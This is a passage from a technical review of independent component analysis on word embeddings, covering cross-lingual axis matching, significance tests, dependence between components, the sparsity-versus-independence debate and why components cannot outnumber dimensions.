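| 100 | 1.42 |
| 200 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 1.55 |

Most of the gain came in the first thousand rounds. In the main experiment, the limit of 10,000 rounds gave 1.57 instead of 1.55, probably because the intruder words were different, so the last change in the table may be partly chance. The averages also don't show whether all the axes improved a little or a few slow ones improved a lot.

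Liu and Han applied FastICA to the internal vectors of language models and found that a few slow components can delay the whole analysis. FastICA normally runs until every component has settled. With a million vectors from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, only two layers reached this point within the allowed number of rounds. When Liu and Han scaled every vector to length 1 before the analysis, eight layers did. Also accepting layers in which 95 percent of the components had settled raised the number to ten. They kept the unsettled components but marked them as unstable, which would be useful for word vectors too.

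A component that has settled within one run may not return in another. Liu and Han also tried the analysis with only 1,000 scaled vectors per layer, each with 768 coordinates. ICA settled in nine layers, one more than with a million vectors. With so little data, some directions look unusual by chance, and ICA may settle quickly on these directions, which would be different with other data.

### Matching axes between seven languages

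Comparing languages is a harder test, because both the words and the vectors differ. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on the fastText embeddings for each of seven languages, so no language could influence another's axes. They used translations only afterwards, to find which axes corresponded.

The comparison between English and Spanish used 11,965 translation pairs covering 4,991 English words. It correlated the English words' values on an English axis with their translations' values on a Spanish axis. If both axes represent ships, *boat* and *barco* should both score high, and *cheese* and *queso* should both be near zero.

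With 300 axes in each language, this gives a table of 90,000 correlations. A greedy algorithm pairs the two axes with the highest correlation, removes them from the table, and repeats until every axis has a partner. Yamagiwa and colleagues matched each of the other six languages with English in this way. They ordered the axes by their average correlation across the six languages and plotted the correlations between English and Spanish for the first 100.

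The matched axes in the plot are clearly correlated, while most unmatched ones have correlations near zero. The five axes with the highest average correlations represent first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals.

Greedy matching exaggerates the similarity because it selects the highest correlations, and the plot exaggerates it further by showing only the best third of the axes. The last pairs to be matched may have nothing in common. But when PCA axes were matched and plotted the same way, the matched axes were less strongly correlated than those from ICA, and many unmatched ones had correlations well away from zero. The better matches for ICA must therefore be partly due to the axes themselves.

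### A significance test for three languages

Greedy matching does not show where the real matches end. To find this point, Li and colleagues adapted a test from brain research. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, tested whether a component found in one person's brain scan also occurs in other people's. Li and colleagues compared languages instead of people.

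The test is based on how similar two components would be if ICA had failed completely and returned a random rotation for each language. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar approximate the squared correlations in that case with a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its one unknown parameter depends only on the average squared correlation between the components of different languages. Random rotations do not change this average, so the program can calculate it from the real components without simulations.

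The test sets a stricter threshold for starting a cluster than for adding to one, because falsely identifying a shared component is a worse mistake than adding one wrong member. Li and colleagues set both error rates to 1 percent. In their data, two components needed a correlation of at least 0.147 to start a cluster, and a component from the third language needed at least 0.111 to join it.

These thresholds are low. Two components with a correlation of 0.147 share only about 2 percent of their variance. The test can show that a resemblance is unlikely to be chance, but not that two axes mean the same thing.

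Li and colleagues found 47 shared clusters, of which 26 contained a component from each of the three languages. Ten contained components from only Japanese and Chinese, seven from only English and Japanese, and four from only English and Chinese. Together, the clusters contained 120 of the 354 components tested, or 34 percent. The last column of the table is calculated from these counts.

| Language | Clusters above 0.8 in Icasso | Components tested | Matched with another language |
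|---|---|---|---|
| English | 118 | 118 | 37 |
| Chinese | 104 | 118 | 40 |
| Japanese | 64 | 118 | 43 |

Li and colleagues tested 118 components in every language, although only English had that many above 0.8, their threshold for stability. At least 54 of the Japanese components and 14 of the Chinese ones were below it. Some of the 47 clusters may therefore include components that another run of ICA would not have produced. The unstable components may also have lowered the percentage of matches, so the results could overstate or understate how consistent the components are across languages.

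The share of matches also depends on how one counts. Li and colleagues put it at about 30 percent, but the 47 of 118 possible clusters they refer to is 40 percent. Clusters with all three languages make up 22 percent of the 118, and less than 9 percent of the 300 components that ICA returns for each language.

They also conclude that Japanese and Chinese share the most meanings, and English and Chinese the fewest. But if the clusters with all three languages are included, Japanese and Chinese share 36 components, English and Japanese 33, and English and Chinese 30. Differences this small are weak evidence about the languages.

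In Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's own brain scans of ten people, about 30 percent of the components joined a cluster, close to the figure for words. They warn that the test treats brain activity and measurement errors alike, so an error that occurs in many scans also counts as a shared component. Fragments of web pages could likewise produce shared components in word vectors. In simulations with heavy-tailed noise, the test produced false clusters in 15 percent of trials, above the intended maximum of 10 percent. Word components have very heavy tails, so the real error rate for words may be above 1 percent.

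### What the matched components look like

Li and colleagues labelled each component with its three highest-scoring words. The table shows four of the shared clusters, with the Japanese and Chinese words translated into English.

| English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| *boat*, *sail*, *buoy* | fishing industry, fisherman, whaling | fisherman, sampan, whaling |
| *nun*, *pope*, *monk* | doctrine, worship, congregation | grace, Christ, prayer |
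| *sum*, *cosine*, *ray* | multiplication, integer, mapping | equation, vector, tangent |
| *verb*, *noun*, *word* | fluency, pronunciation, dialect | speech, fluency, proverb |

Each row has a recognisable theme, but the components within it differ in emphasis. In the first row, the English component is about boats, while the other two are about fishing. In the last row, the English words are grammatical terms, while the Japanese and Chinese words mostly concern speaking. None of the English words in the table has a direct translation in the same row. One would expect this if the components overlap without being the same.

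Five people who knew English, Japanese and Chinese judged whether the words in each cluster belonged to the same category. In one example from the questionnaire, the correct answer is yes: the cluster contains *eyes*, *see* and *rib* in English, words for *vision* and *retina* in Japanese, and words for *look* and *eye* in Chinese. In another, the correct answer is no, because the Japanese words mean *courtesy*, *string* and *redundancy*.

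The judges' answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364. This statistic measures how much the judges agree with each other beyond what chance would produce. Two judges gave the same answer 70.2 percent of the time, and chance alone would have produced 53.1 percent, so

kappa = (0.702 − 0.531)/(1 − 0.531) ≈ 0.364.

By a common convention, this kappa counts as "fair" agreement between the judges. It would be just as high if the judges had agreed that most of the clusters made no sense, so it doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the components agree fairly well with human judgement.

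The chance level of agreement, 0.531, can be used to estimate how often the judges accepted the match. If a share p of all answers was "yes", two random answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.531 when p is about 0.62 or 0.38. So the judges accepted the match in about 62 or 38 percent of their answers, but the published numbers don't show which. Even at 62 percent, they would have rejected it more than a third of the time.

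### Translating words with the matched axes

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether the axes matched well enough to translate words from English into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. After matching the axes with one set of translations, they took 1,500 new English words and looked for the nearest word to each among 50,000 words in the other language. An answer counted only if the nearest word was a correct translation.

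Yamagiwa and colleagues compared ICA and PCA with two methods that learn from translations how to convert English vectors into those of other languages. Least squares can use any matrix for this, while the Procrustes method can use only rotations and reflections. They then repeated the test after multiplying each language's vectors by a different random matrix, which rotates and stretches the cloud of word vectors. They ran both tests on the 157-language vectors and on vectors from MUSE, a collection whose languages are already aligned with each other.

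| Vectors | Method | Original vectors | After random distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 languages | Least squares | 84.72% | 55.28% |
| 157 languages | Procrustes | 84.95% | 18.72% |
| 157 languages | ICA | 19.48% | 18.60% |
| 157 languages | PCA | 0.92% | 0.64% |
| MUSE | Least squares | 78.91% | 51.44% |
| MUSE | Procrustes | 78.41% | 20.19% |
| MUSE | ICA | 43.27% | 43.31% |
| MUSE | PCA | 2.13% | 0.40% |

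Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that ICA "performed comparably to the supervised baselines", but on the 157-language vectors it was comparable only to Procrustes, and only after the distortion. On the original vectors, Procrustes translated more than four times as many words correctly as ICA. Least squares was better than ICA in every test.

The distortion also hurts Procrustes in particular, because a rotation can't undo stretching. ICA whitens the vectors first, which removes the stretching. Yamagiwa and colleagues only centred the vectors and scaled them to length 1 before using Procrustes. Whitening them as well would probably have restored much of Procrustes' accuracy.

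Still, 19 percent is a strong result for ICA. A random guess among 50,000 words would almost never be right, and PCA scored less than 1 percent with the same matching procedure. Yamagiwa and colleagues did use translations to match the ICA axes, and they acknowledge that this step is supervised. But they used the translations only to order 300 existing axes, whereas Procrustes uses them to fit a whole rotation with 44,850 angles.

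The test also puts ICA at a disadvantage because it uses all 300 axes, and after whitening, badly matched axes count as much as well-matched ones. Even a perfectly matched axis for ships may not distinguish *boat* from *sail*. The low score is therefore compatible with a smaller number of good matches, and the Icasso results suggest that many axes would not match well even between two runs on the same language.

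### What the distortion shows about repeated runs

In theory, the distortion should not affect ICA, because whitening the distorted vectors gives the same cloud, apart from a rotation or reflection, with the same least Gaussian directions. The average translation accuracy for the 157-language vectors barely changed, but accuracy for Spanish fell from 27.20 to 22.73 percent, while accuracy for German and Russian rose by about a point or less. FastICA had searched the same cloud from a different starting position, so these shifts roughly indicate how much accuracy varies between runs.

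ICA does better on MUSE than on the 157-language vectors, and a difference in the underlying vectors is a likelier reason than the one Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest, which is that the MUSE languages are already aligned. By the same reasoning as before, an alignment that only rotates the vectors should make no difference to ICA, and ICA's accuracy on MUSE was the same after the distortion had destroyed the alignment. The underlying vectors differ because MUSE is based on fastText's older Wikipedia vectors, and encyclopedia articles in different languages probably resemble each other more than web pages do. If so, the number of shared axes depends heavily on the training texts.

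### BERT and image models

Yamagiwa and colleagues used the same matching procedure to compare English fastText with BERT. They ran ICA on 100,000 BERT vectors from news sentences and paired each with the fastText vector of the same word. BERT vectors have 768 coordinates, so each of the 300 fastText axes had many possible matches.

The ICA axes again matched much better than the PCA axes. The best-matched axes included those for first names, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. In one example, values on the BERT axis for ships depended on meaning and not just on spelling. *Shore* had high values in two places where it meant a coast, but a value near zero in "shore up".

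Li and colleagues also tried BERT, with English, Japanese and Chinese translations of TED talks, but ICA did not converge. They attribute this to the small amount of data.

Yamagiwa and colleagues took 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, which is sorted into 1,000 classes, and computed vectors for them with five image-recognition models. They matched the axes of one model, ViT-Base, with those of the other four, and then with those of English fastText, using the class names. On one axis, pictures of bottles and beer had high values in ViT-Base and several other image models, and the matching fastText axis had high values for *beer*, *bottle* and *wine*.

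This comparison is the weakest, because ViT-Base comes from CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with their captions, so we should expect its axes to have something in common with those of words. Yamagiwa and colleagues reply that ViT-Base also matches models such as ResMLP and Swin Transformer, which did not learn from captions. But the usual versions of these models learned to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes, which people had chosen and named. An axis for alcoholic drinks could arise because several classes are kinds of bottles and glasses.

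The number of matched axes is not evidence either. Greedy matching found matches in all four other models for 276 of ViT-Base's ICA axes and 292 of its PCA axes, although the PCA matches were less clear.

### How far "universal" is justified

Yamagiwa and colleagues describe the meanings of the ICA axes as nearly universal across languages, algorithms, and words and images. A separate claim is that the clouds of words in different languages have similar shapes. The success of Procrustes on the original vectors is good evidence for this, and researchers knew about the similarity before anyone tried ICA. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that BERT models trained separately on English, Chinese and French also represented sentences in more similar ways than untrained models did.

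The stronger claim is that ICA finds the same axes in each cloud. Similarly shaped clouds do not guarantee this, as the failure of PCA shows. The evidence supports the claim for some broad topics, such as ships, religion and food, which came back in separate analyses of unrelated languages, but not for most of the 300 axes. The 26 clusters that Li and colleagues found in all three languages are a more realistic guide to how many axes recur than the plots of the 100 best matches, though the number would change with a stricter selection of stable components or a different embedding.

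All seven sets of vectors also came from the same training method and the same two kinds of source, Wikipedia and the web. The axes shared across languages may therefore partly reflect what people write about online.

Liu and Han provide a small additional check by running ICA on the fixed input vectors of two separately developed language models, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. These vectors serve as a table of static embeddings for each model. For *bank*, the five strongest components in Gemma were labelled "Bank", "Common Word", "Money", "Hotel" and "Cook". In Qwen they were "Bank", "Simulation", "Common Words", "Money" and "Letter B". Three of the five labels are essentially the same. We would expect this overlap if the models share some axes but not others, though this is only one word and nobody measured how strongly the components correlate.

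Some components may be specific to a language. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) ran ICA on newer embedding models and examined the components that stood out most in particular tasks. In a task pairing English and Finnish sentences, the words with extreme values on the component that stood out most included some related to Finnish and translation. In a task pairing English and French, they included words related to America and France.

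## The dependence that remains between components

Real word vectors do not follow the mixing model exactly. This is one reason components change from run to run, and it also means that "independent" components are not fully independent. In 300 dimensions, ICA can adjust 44,850 angles, as many as there are pairs of components. But independence requires infinitely many equations to hold for every pair, one for each choice of the functions h₁ and h₂, and usually no set of angles satisfies them all. ICA then returns the least dependent axes it can find.

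Components can remain dependent even when the data is very simple. In *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations*, Bénichou and Saito studied vectors with a 1 in one random position and 0 everywhere else, like words that each belong to exactly one topic. They found that in more than two dimensions, no invertible linear transformation makes the coordinates independent.

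### Measuring dependence with squares

Whitening sets the ordinary correlation E(SᵢSⱼ) to zero for every pair of components, so it can't reveal the dependence that remains. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) square both values first and use

E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²),

the average over all words of the product of the two squares. They call it the higher-order correlation. For independent components it equals E(Sᵢ²)·E(Sⱼ²), which is 1 because every component has variance 1.

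When the score is above 1, words far from zero on one component tend to be far from zero on the other, and when it is below 1, they tend to be close to zero on the other. Any score other than 1 is proof of dependence, but a score of 1 is not proof of independence, because dependent components can also score exactly 1.

As an invented example, take 100 words, of which 25 have to do with food or drink.

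| Words | Number | "Dishes" | "Beer" | Product | Product of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to food or drink | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other food and drink | 16 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dishes only | 4 | 4 | −1 | −4 | 16 |
| Beer only | 4 | −1 | 4 | −4 | 16 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

Each component has mean 0 and variance (5·16 + 20·1)/100 = 1. The correlation is (16 − 16 − 16 + 16)/100 = 0, but the higher-order correlation is (16 + 64 + 64 + 256)/100 = 4. The two values are independent among the 25 food and drink words, since one word in five scores 4 on "dishes" whatever its value on "beer". They are dependent over the whole vocabulary, because any word with a nonzero "dishes" value concerns food or drink and so also has a nonzero "beer" value.

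No rotation removes this dependence. If we turn the axes by an angle θ, the score becomes 5 − (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is 4 on the original axes and 4.5 at 45 degrees. The original axes also have the highest excess kurtosis, 10 compared with 9.5 at 45 degrees, so a version of ICA based on kurtosis would keep them.

The same trade-off applies with 300 components. As with varimax, a rotation that raises the total kurtosis lowers the total of the higher-order correlations, which are averages over words of the product of two components' squared values. The data limit how far a rotation can reduce this total.

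### Dependent components tend to be related in meaning

Oyama and colleagues computed the scores for 300-dimensional SGNS vectors of all 253,854 different words in text8. An earlier Japanese version of the study, *依存関係の大きさは意味の関連性を表す* (大山, 山際 and 下平, 2024), shows that many of the 44,850 pairs of components score above 1. The table gives some top words for five components, each with a partner it depends on strongly and one it hardly depends on.

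| Component | Dependent partner | Score | Nearly independent partner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dishes*, *sauce* | *beer*, *ale* | 1.927 | *statesman*, *astronomer* | 0.990 |
| *rabbi*, *talmud* | *judah*, *israelites* | 1.975 | *and*, *was* | 0.993 |
| *blood*, *organs* | *disorder*, *mental* | 2.124 | *and*, *was* | 0.996 |
| *instrument*, *guitars* | *concerto*, *fugue* | 2.247 | *genus*, *species* | 1.065 |
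| *organization*, *interpol* | *unesco*, *itu* | 2.964 | *actress*, *footballer* | 1.073 |

The component in the last row is not independent of any other. Oyama and colleagues found no partner for it with a score closer to 1 than 1.073. The component and its dependent partner both have *interpol* among their top words, so ICA may have split the topic of international organisations between two axes.

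However, two components can have a high score without being clearly related. In the Japanese version, the component for acids has a score of 2.480 with a component whose top words are *morphisms*, *homomorphism*, *hydrogen*, *wavelengths* and *metadata*. *Hydrogen* fits with acids, but the list as a whole has no theme.

For a broader test, Oyama and colleagues took each of the 100 most skewed components and asked GPT-4o mini which of two other components was more closely related to it. They picked one candidate from the five components with the highest scores for that component and the other at random from the lowest 30 percent. They gave the model the top five words of each component and asked every question twice, with the order changed.

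| Rank of the dependent component | Chosen as more related | Low-scoring component chosen | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 69.0% | 27.0% | 4.0% |
| 2nd | 65.0% | 33.0% | 2.0% |
| 3rd | 64.0% | 32.5% | 3.5% |
| 4th | 64.5% | 33.5% | 2.0% |
| 5th | 56.5% | 40.5% | 3.0% |

The first row is good evidence that dependence is related to meaning, although the model chose the low-scoring component in more than a quarter of its answers. The fifth row is much weaker evidence. If the two answers about a component usually agree, it contains only about 100 independent judgements, and a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten. Oyama and colleagues did not compare their score with a simpler measure, such as the cosine similarity that *Axis Tour* uses to place components side by side.

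Breaking the score down by word shows where the dependence comes from. For the components for DNA and acids, which score 2.323, the largest contributions come from *ribose*, *deoxyribose* and *phosphodiester*. Each contribution is the square of the product that Musil and Mareček used to find *growl*. For *ribose* it is 3,756, so the word lies roughly eight standard deviations from zero on both components. But the six largest contributions make up only about 5 percent of the score's excess over 1, so the dependence must come from many words.

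More than four fifths of the vocabulary occurs fewer than ten times in text8, and each of these rare words counts as much as *the* in the score. The top words used as labels all occur at least 100 times, so the score and the labels are largely based on different words. If rare words simply had shorter vectors, the scores of all pairs would rise, but that would not explain why *dishes* depends on *beer* and not on *astronomer*.

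### The tree of components

To show how the components are connected, Oyama and colleagues drew a map of the 150 components with the best intrusion scores. These form 11,175 pairs, too many to draw, so the map shows only a maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the components without loops and has the highest total pair score. The program goes through the pairs from the highest score to the lowest and adds a link unless it would close a loop. The resulting tree has 149 links and includes each component's link to its strongest partner.

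Neighbouring components often form recognisable groups. Oyama and colleagues interpret the linked components *spacecraft*, *aircraft* and *ship* as vehicles, and *license*, *windows* and *cpu* as computing. The component for blood and organs is a hub linked to those for DNA, infections, medicine and mental disorders.

Longer paths change subject step by step. One runs from computer processors through electricity, light and colours to clothing. The words that contribute most to each link show how its two subjects are related: *diodes* connects electricity with light, *monochromatic* connects light with colours, and *sash* connects colours with clothing. Another path runs from operating systems through software licences and legal rights to courts.

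Some links depend on a word with two meanings. The component for plants has a score above 2 with a component whose top words are *families*, *family*, *older* and *household*. The words behind this link include *betulaceae* and *caryophyllales*, a family and an order of plants, so the link connects botanical families with households. Other links exist mainly because a tree must connect every component. The component for *less*, *than* and *more* is linked to the one for combustion engines with a score of only 1.442, partly because of *dirtier*.

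The tree also leaves out strong links that would close a loop, so two closely related components can end up far apart.

Oyama and colleagues tested whether the tree captures something useful by building one for all 300 components, dividing it into clusters and averaging the components in each cluster. With 20 clusters, the resulting vectors had an average correlation of 0.23 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.17 when the components were grouped at random. With 100 clusters, the correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.29 for random groups. Clustering hardly helped with PCA components, which scored 0.17 with 20 clusters and 0.16 with random groups. The *Axis Tour* comparison lacked this kind of random control.

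### Sparse or independent?

If the components remain dependent, their independence may not be the reason they are readable. A similar question arose in brain research, where ICA separates patterns of activity in scans. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that FastICA and another common algorithm, Infomax, succeed because the patterns are sparse, each involving only a small part of the brain. In word embeddings, words take the place of small brain regions, so a component is sparse if nearly all words lie close to zero on it.

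Daubechies and colleagues tested this with pictures of 100 by 100 points. Each of two components had a rectangular box of active points against a background, and the two algorithms had to recover the components from two mixtures. In one experiment, the boxes covered 15 and 20 percent of the picture. The components were independent when the boxes overlapped on 3 percent of the picture, since 0.15·0.20 = 0.03. Both algorithms failed in this case but succeeded when the boxes did not overlap, which made the components dependent. With boxes of only 4 and 5 percent, both succeeded at every overlap tested.

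They then showed three people two flashing wedges, each covering a third of a disc. The wedges were independent when they overlapped by a third of their area. The algorithms did little or no better at this overlap than at others, but they usually did better when the analysis included more of the brain, so that the active regions were a smaller share of it.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the failures came instead from the shape of the components' distributions. A component includes both the box and the background, and with medium or large boxes its distribution has two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero. FastICA used kurtosis in these experiments, so it had almost no information for separating such components. Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulations with independent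 components and added a very large box. In the table, an error below 0.1 means good separation. ICA-EBM is an algorithm that adapts to more kinds of distribution than FastICA.

| Box | Excess kurtosis of the two components | FastICA error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

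FastICA did best with the very large box, where most points are active and the component is therefore not sparse in the sense used by Daubechies and colleagues. Calhoun and colleagues also found that Daubechies and colleagues had wrongly presented two components as Gaussian. Each was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis above 3. Because ICA can't separate Gaussian components, Daubechies and colleagues had attributed the successful separation of these two to sparsity.

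Calhoun and colleagues explain the failures convincingly, but they don't show that FastICA needs independence. It failed in two of the four cases in the table, although the components are independent in all four, and it succeeded with dependent boxes in the original simulations. The shape of the distributions explains both results better than independence does. The very large box doesn't rule out sparsity either, because ICA centres the data first, after which most points lie near zero and the few background points stand out. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on where one puts zero. They also did not repeat the experiment with the wedges.

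The two explanations are especially hard to separate for word vectors. The average of log cosh y falls below its Gaussian value on heavy-tailed components, so FastICA makes that average as small as it can. Because log cosh y grows like |y|, this roughly means finding axes with a small average absolute value while the variance stays at 1, a standard way to look for sparse components. Daubechies and colleagues also point out that if the components are assumed to have densities proportional to e^(−α|u|), the most probable solution balances accuracy against the sum of absolute values, as sparse methods do.

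Sparsity and independence are still different aims, as *The Generalized Spike Process, Sparsity, and Statistical Independence* stresses. For the vectors with a single 1, Bénichou and Saito found that the same axes are best for both aims if there are at least five dimensions and only rotations and reflections are allowed. The best axes differ if any invertible transformation is allowed. ICA on word vectors is limited to rotations once the data are whitened, so the sparsest and most independent axes may often be similar there too.

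Word components have heavy tails, so FastICA should work well on word vectors under either explanation. Its success is therefore not evidence that word meanings are built from independent features. A component such as [dishes] is better understood as a direction along which a small group of words has unusually large values, and that group can overlap with the [beer] group far more than expected by chance.

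A feature that divides the vocabulary into two equal halves would be a better test. Its values would have two peaks and negative excess kurtosis, so it could be independent of the other features without being sparse. But the fastText components all had positive excess kurtosis, so either the embeddings contain no strong feature of this kind or such features are spread over several axes.

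## Why there are never more components than dimensions

The 300-dimensional fastText vectors have at most 300 components, however many topics the training texts cover. This is because ICA computes each component as a weighted sum of the original coordinates and makes the components uncorrelated.

### The proof

Let X be the centred table of word vectors, with n rows and d columns (50,000 words and 300 coordinates, for example). Each column is a list of n numbers, one per word. A component is also such a list, and since S = XB, it equals

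b₁·(column 1) + b₂·(column 2) + … + b_d·(column d),

where the weights come from one column of B. All the lists that can be built from d columns in this way form a space of at most d dimensions, even though each list has 50,000 entries.

Now take any k components s₁ to sₖ. Their means are zero, so two uncorrelated components have an inner product of zero. Since each component has variance 1, its inner product with itself is n. Suppose that some weighted sum of the components is zero:

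c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₖsₖ = 0.

Taking the inner product of both sides with s₁ removes every term except the first and leaves c₁n = 0, so c₁ is zero. The same step with s₂, s₃ and so on shows that the other weights are also zero. The components are therefore linearly independent. A space of at most d dimensions can't contain more than d linearly independent lists, so k ≤ d.

The proof doesn't depend on non-Gaussianity, so the limit also applies to PCA and varimax, and a better search algorithm can't raise it. Adding more words can't raise it either, because that makes the columns longer without adding new ones.

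The limit disappears if the components may be correlated. A 300-dimensional space can hold 600 directions, but some of them must be correlated with each other. The correlation matrix of k components in d dimensions has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to k, so its squared entries add up to at least k²/d. With 600 components in 300 dimensions, the squared correlations of a component with the 599 others therefore add up to at least 1 on average. The individual correlations can still be small, with a typical size of about 0.04.

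### More voices than microphones

Yamagiwa and colleagues list the limit among their study's limitations. Like Li and colleagues, they attribute it to the linearity of ICA. Both groups are right about unmixing, the step that computes components from vectors, but a word vector could still be a mixture of more than 300 features.

In the cocktail party problem, three people can talk in a room with two microphones. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) even calls it artificial to require two microphones for two sources, since one should be enough to tell many sounds apart. With three speakers and two microphones, the mixing equation x = As still holds, but A has two rows and three columns. Similarly, a 300-dimensional word vector could be a weighted sum of 1,000 feature directions.

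Multiplying the two recordings by a matrix W cannot recover all three voices. The product is Wx = WAs, which equals s for all possible voices only if WA is the 3-by-3 identity matrix. That matrix has rank 3, but WA has rank at most 2 because W has only two columns. Any linear method therefore leaves at least one voice mixed with others.

*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* points out that the directions in A can sometimes be recovered even though the sources cannot. The algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019), for instance, can handle at most d(d + 1)/2 sources, or 45,150 in 300 dimensions.

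### Three meanings in two dimensions

Suppose that an embedding has only two dimensions but mixes three meanings. "Cars" has the direction (1, 0), "Italian" has (0, 1) and "racing" has (0.71, 0.71). We ignore whitening for now because it would change these directions.

*Jockey* has the value 1 for racing and 0 for the other two meanings, so its vector is (0.71, 0.71). *Lancia*, an Italian make of car, has 0.71 for cars, 0.71 for Italian and 0 for racing, so its vector is the same. No method that uses only the vectors can tell the two words apart. More generally, adding an amount t to a word's racing value and subtracting 0.71t from each of its other two values leaves its vector unchanged, so infinitely many sets of values produce each vector.

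We could try to measure racing separately with a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For this sum to equal 1 for *jockey*, the weights must add up to about 1.41, so at least one must be nonzero. The sum will then also be nonzero for words that are only about cars, words that are only Italian, or both kinds.

One way to choose between the explanations is to assume that most words have few meanings. Suppose that each meaning applies to one word in ten, independently of the others. Then 0.1·0.9·0.9 = 8.1 percent of words are only about racing, while 0.1·0.1·0.9 = 0.9 percent are about cars and Italian but not racing. If both kinds of word are equally likely to be at (0.71, 0.71), a word there has a 90 percent chance of being about racing. Choosing the more likely explanation would be correct for *jockey*, but it would mistake *lancia*, which is about cars and Italian, for a word about racing.

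A stronger assumption removes the ambiguity completely. If a word either has a meaning with the value 1 or lacks it, only eight vectors are possible:

| Meanings | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cars nor Italian | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Cars | (1, 0) | (1.71, 0.71) |
| Italian | (0, 1) | (0.71, 1.71) |
| Cars and Italian | (1, 1) | (1.71, 1.71) |

All eight vectors are different, so a program could look up a word's vector in the table and read off all three meanings. Two coordinates can therefore hold three on-off features, although no linear formula can extract them. Even a weighted sum with a cutoff would fail for racing, because (1, 1), which lacks racing, lies inside the square formed by the four vectors that have it.

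Musil and Mareček conclude that the features ICA finds in word vectors tend to be binary. If they were exactly binary, the table would be a realistic model. But the skewness and kurtosis of the fastText components suggest mostly graded values, which bring the ambiguity back.

Extra information could also separate the two words. In the original text, *jockey* occurs near *horse* and *lancia* near *engine*, a difference this small embedding does not capture. A third dimension would give racing a direction that is not a sum of the other two.

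Whitening does not rescue the third meaning. Suppose that the three meanings are independent sources like those in the earlier example with cars and Italian, each equal to 3 for one word in ten and to −1/3 for the rest. After whitening, the two axes with the highest total kurtosis are

- first axis = 0.85·cars − 0.15·Italian + 0.50·racing
- second axis = −0.15·cars + 0.85·Italian + 0.50·racing

Racing is split evenly between the two axes. A word only about cars has values of 2.44 and −0.89, a word both Italian and about cars has 1.95 on each axis, and a word only about racing has 1.26 on each. Someone who labelled the axes [cars] and [italian] from their top words would read the racing word as [cars] + [italian], only somewhat weaker than *ferrari*.

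### What the number of components means

The number of components mainly reflects how many dimensions the designers chose for the embeddings before training. ICA returns 300 components for fastText in every language and 512 for Musil and Mareček's vectors because the vectors have that many dimensions.

Users of ICA can also get fewer components than dimensions by first reducing the vectors with PCA. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), which applies ICA to the internal vectors of the language model Llama 3, notes that the algorithm always returns the number of components requested, up to the dimension of the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain in their review of identifiability that the standard model has as many components as observed variables mainly because this simplifies the mathematics by giving the mixing matrix a unique inverse. The model also has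 no separate noise term, partly because some of the many components can represent noise.

The limit may matter little for word vectors. Musil and Mareček's annotator found no meaning in almost a quarter of the components, and most clusters of English fastText components were not stable. These results may mean that the embeddings have more axes than they need, in which case they should have room for every feature.

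However, an unreadable component could also be a blend of several features that have no axis of their own, like racing in the example, rather than noise. One could test this by training embeddings of several sizes on the same text and counting the readable components in each. If the unreadable components are noise, more dimensions should only add more noise, but if they are blends, more dimensions should separate some of them into readable components.

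Counting the readable components doesn't give the number of meanings either, because ICA may divide a subject finely or coarsely. In Musil and Mareček's news vectors, years, basketball scores and percentages each have their own component. A person listing the basic concepts of English would probably put all three under numbers. The finer division presumably reflects how often newspapers print each kind of number and how much the surrounding words differ between kinds.

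A meaning doesn't need its own component. *Growl* had high values on the components for sound and animals, and 300 components form 44,850 such pairs. So although the number of dimensions limits how many components ICA can return, combinations of those components can express far more meanings.

### Nonlinear ICA

The limit comes from linear unmixing, so one option is to allow nonlinear unmixing. Li and colleagues suggest nonlinear ICA for future work on word embeddings but say they had no time to try it. They used linear ICA, as did Musil and Mareček, Yamagiwa and colleagues, and Oyama and colleagues.

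Nonlinear ICA assumes that x = f(s), where f can be any smooth, invertible function of the sources s. Far too many solutions then have independent components. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this argument to a construction Darmois published in 1952.

For example, height and weight are dependent, since tall people tend to weigh more. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together still determine weight. If independence is the only requirement, height is therefore a valid component, and weight would have been just as valid if we had started with it.

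The same construction works for word vectors. We could take any blend of the cars and Italian components as the first component. The second could be a word's percentile on some other coordinate among words with the same value of the blend. The two would be independent, so independence would give us no reason to prefer cars and Italian over the blend. We can't use non-Gaussianity to choose either, because a nonlinear method can stretch a component until its distribution has any shape we like.

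### Adding an auxiliary variable

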